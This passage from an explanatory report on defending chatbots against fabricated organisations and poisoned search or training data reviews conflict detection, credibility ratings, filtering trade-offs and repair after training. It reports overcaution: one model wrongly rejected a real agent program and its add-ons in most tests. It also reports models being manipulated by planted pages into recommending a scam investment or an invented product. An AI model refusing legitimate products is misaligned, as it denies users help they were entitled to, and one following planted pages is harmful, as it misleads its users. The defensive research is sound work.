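A specific warning can have a larger effect. *ScamWorld* (2026) sent AI agents to a reconstructed investment site that promised an 8,000% return and displayed a fabricated endorsement from Elon Musk. Five of six models went ahead with the investment. When a one-sentence warning was added, a model stopped at its first step and named both warning signs. This is a single example, and a page from a fabricated institute may not have warning signs as obvious as these.

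### Reporting disagreement and source quality

Some defences aim to show users that the evidence is disputed. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) splits an answer into individual claims and compares each with every retrieved document. It marks a claim as conflicted if at least one document supports it and another contradicts it. The method classified 93.5% of 2,293 test items correctly.

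Asking models to acknowledge disagreement had little effect. Even with detailed instructions, the share of conflicted claims in reports by GPT-5.4 Mini fell only from 51.3% to 50.2%. Giving a model a list of the detected conflicts and asking it to answer again worked better. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, this raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score from 84.9% to 89.0%. The model scored 86.8% when given only a general instruction to consider the evidence.

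Checking an answer with 20 claims against ten documents takes 200 extra comparisons. The method also gives a conspiracy site the same weight as a scientific body. For Tarnwick, it would find conflict only where other sources discuss the same subject, such as a named water filter. If every retrieved page repeats the same false founding date, the conflict score is zero.

A chatbot could also show users how reliable its sources are. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) found that assistants differed significantly in the credibility of the sites they cited. Facebook was among the ten most cited sources for most assistants, but not for Perplexity. A rating beside each link would make a source's credibility easier to see, but most new organisations would have no rating. A rating based on a page's style could make a polished fabrication look better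 than an amateur site run by a real charity.

Keeping source labels visible to the model has had mixed results. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that keeps retrieved passages separate from what the model recalls and groups compatible claims. Preserving source labels raised accuracy by 2.1 percentage points on one question set and lowered it by 0.7 on another, for an overall gain of 0.6.

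### What companies disclose

Google's spam policy now covers attempts to manipulate its AI answers, but Google does not publish how many it catches or how many legitimate sites it removes by mistake. The largest AI companies keep their training-data filters secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether those filters check that an organisation exists.

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, a company's cheaper models were often easier to mislead. Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended the promoted product in 12.5% of cases, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. DeepSeek V4 Flash recommended it in 20.1% of cases and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 9.1%. Users who choose a cheaper model may not realise that it also offers weaker protection. Chen and colleagues argue that companies should provide basic source checks in every price tier.

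### Repair after training

A retrieval system is easier to repair than a trained model. A chatbot's operator can remove Tarnwick's site from the search results and can also look up which retrieved documents led to a particular answer. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, treats such tracing as a separate stage of protection. Tracing is easier if the system selects exact passages before it writes each sentence, because each sentence then keeps a link to its sources.

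A claim in the model's weights has no link to its source. The developer can search the training corpus for Tarnwick's name, as Jung and Gonen searched Dolma for theirs, and outsiders can do the same if the corpus is public. The search shows which documents mention Tarnwick, but not which of them the model learned a claim from. It can also miss documents that repeat Tarnwick's findings without naming it, and the search index takes a lot of storage.

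The developer can then delete the documents and train a new model, which is expensive. Further training on true statements costs less, but it has corrected models' direct answers more reliably than their decisions, and researchers have not yet tested whether it can teach a model that an organisation does not exist. In the meantime, the developer can add an accurate account of the fabrication to the prompt whenever a user asks about Tarnwick.

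### Real organisations that look invented

Almost every defence that would catch Tarnwick would also catch some real organisations, such as new charities with few links and little press coverage. If a developer removes their websites from the corpus, the model will learn even less about them.

The size of this cost depends on how common fabricated sites are. If *s* is the share of small organisations' sites that are fabricated, then

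real sites removed per fabricated site removed = [(1 − *s*) / *s*] × (share of real sites removed / share of fabricated sites removed)

A hypothetical filter that removes 90% of fabricated sites and 20% of real ones would remove 22 real sites for each fabricated one if 1% of sites were fabricated. If half were fabricated, it would remove about one real site for every four or five fabricated ones. Nobody has measured the share of sites that are fabricated, so a developer who adopts such a filter does not know how many real sites it removes for each fabricated one.

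Giving doubtful sites less weight is gentler than removing them, but it could still leave a model with too little text to learn about a real charity that has only ten pages in the corpus. Graf and colleagues point out that an attacker may find it easier to dominate the available text in a smaller language, which makes filtering more important. But real organisations that use such a language are also likely to have fewer links and independent mentions, so a filter based on those signals would remove more of them.

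Chen and colleagues observed both kinds of error in ten tests about add-ons for OpenClaw, a real AI agent program. With genuine search results, GPT-5.4 Mini gave sound answers in all ten tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave no useful answers and wrongly rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons in eight tests. When the researchers inserted three false pages promoting an invented add-on, GPT-5.4 Mini recommended it in all ten tests and Claude always rejected it. Claude did not wrongly reject real products in smaller tests of other software, so its excessive caution may be specific to OpenClaw.

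A chatbot that searches the web can reduce this trade-off by attributing its description of a small charity to the charity's own website and saying that it found no independent confirmation. The user then learns what the charity does without being assured that it is genuine. Ordinary pretraining offers no equivalent, because the model can learn a claim without learning where it came from. The developer has to decide how much of the charity's text to include before anyone asks about it.
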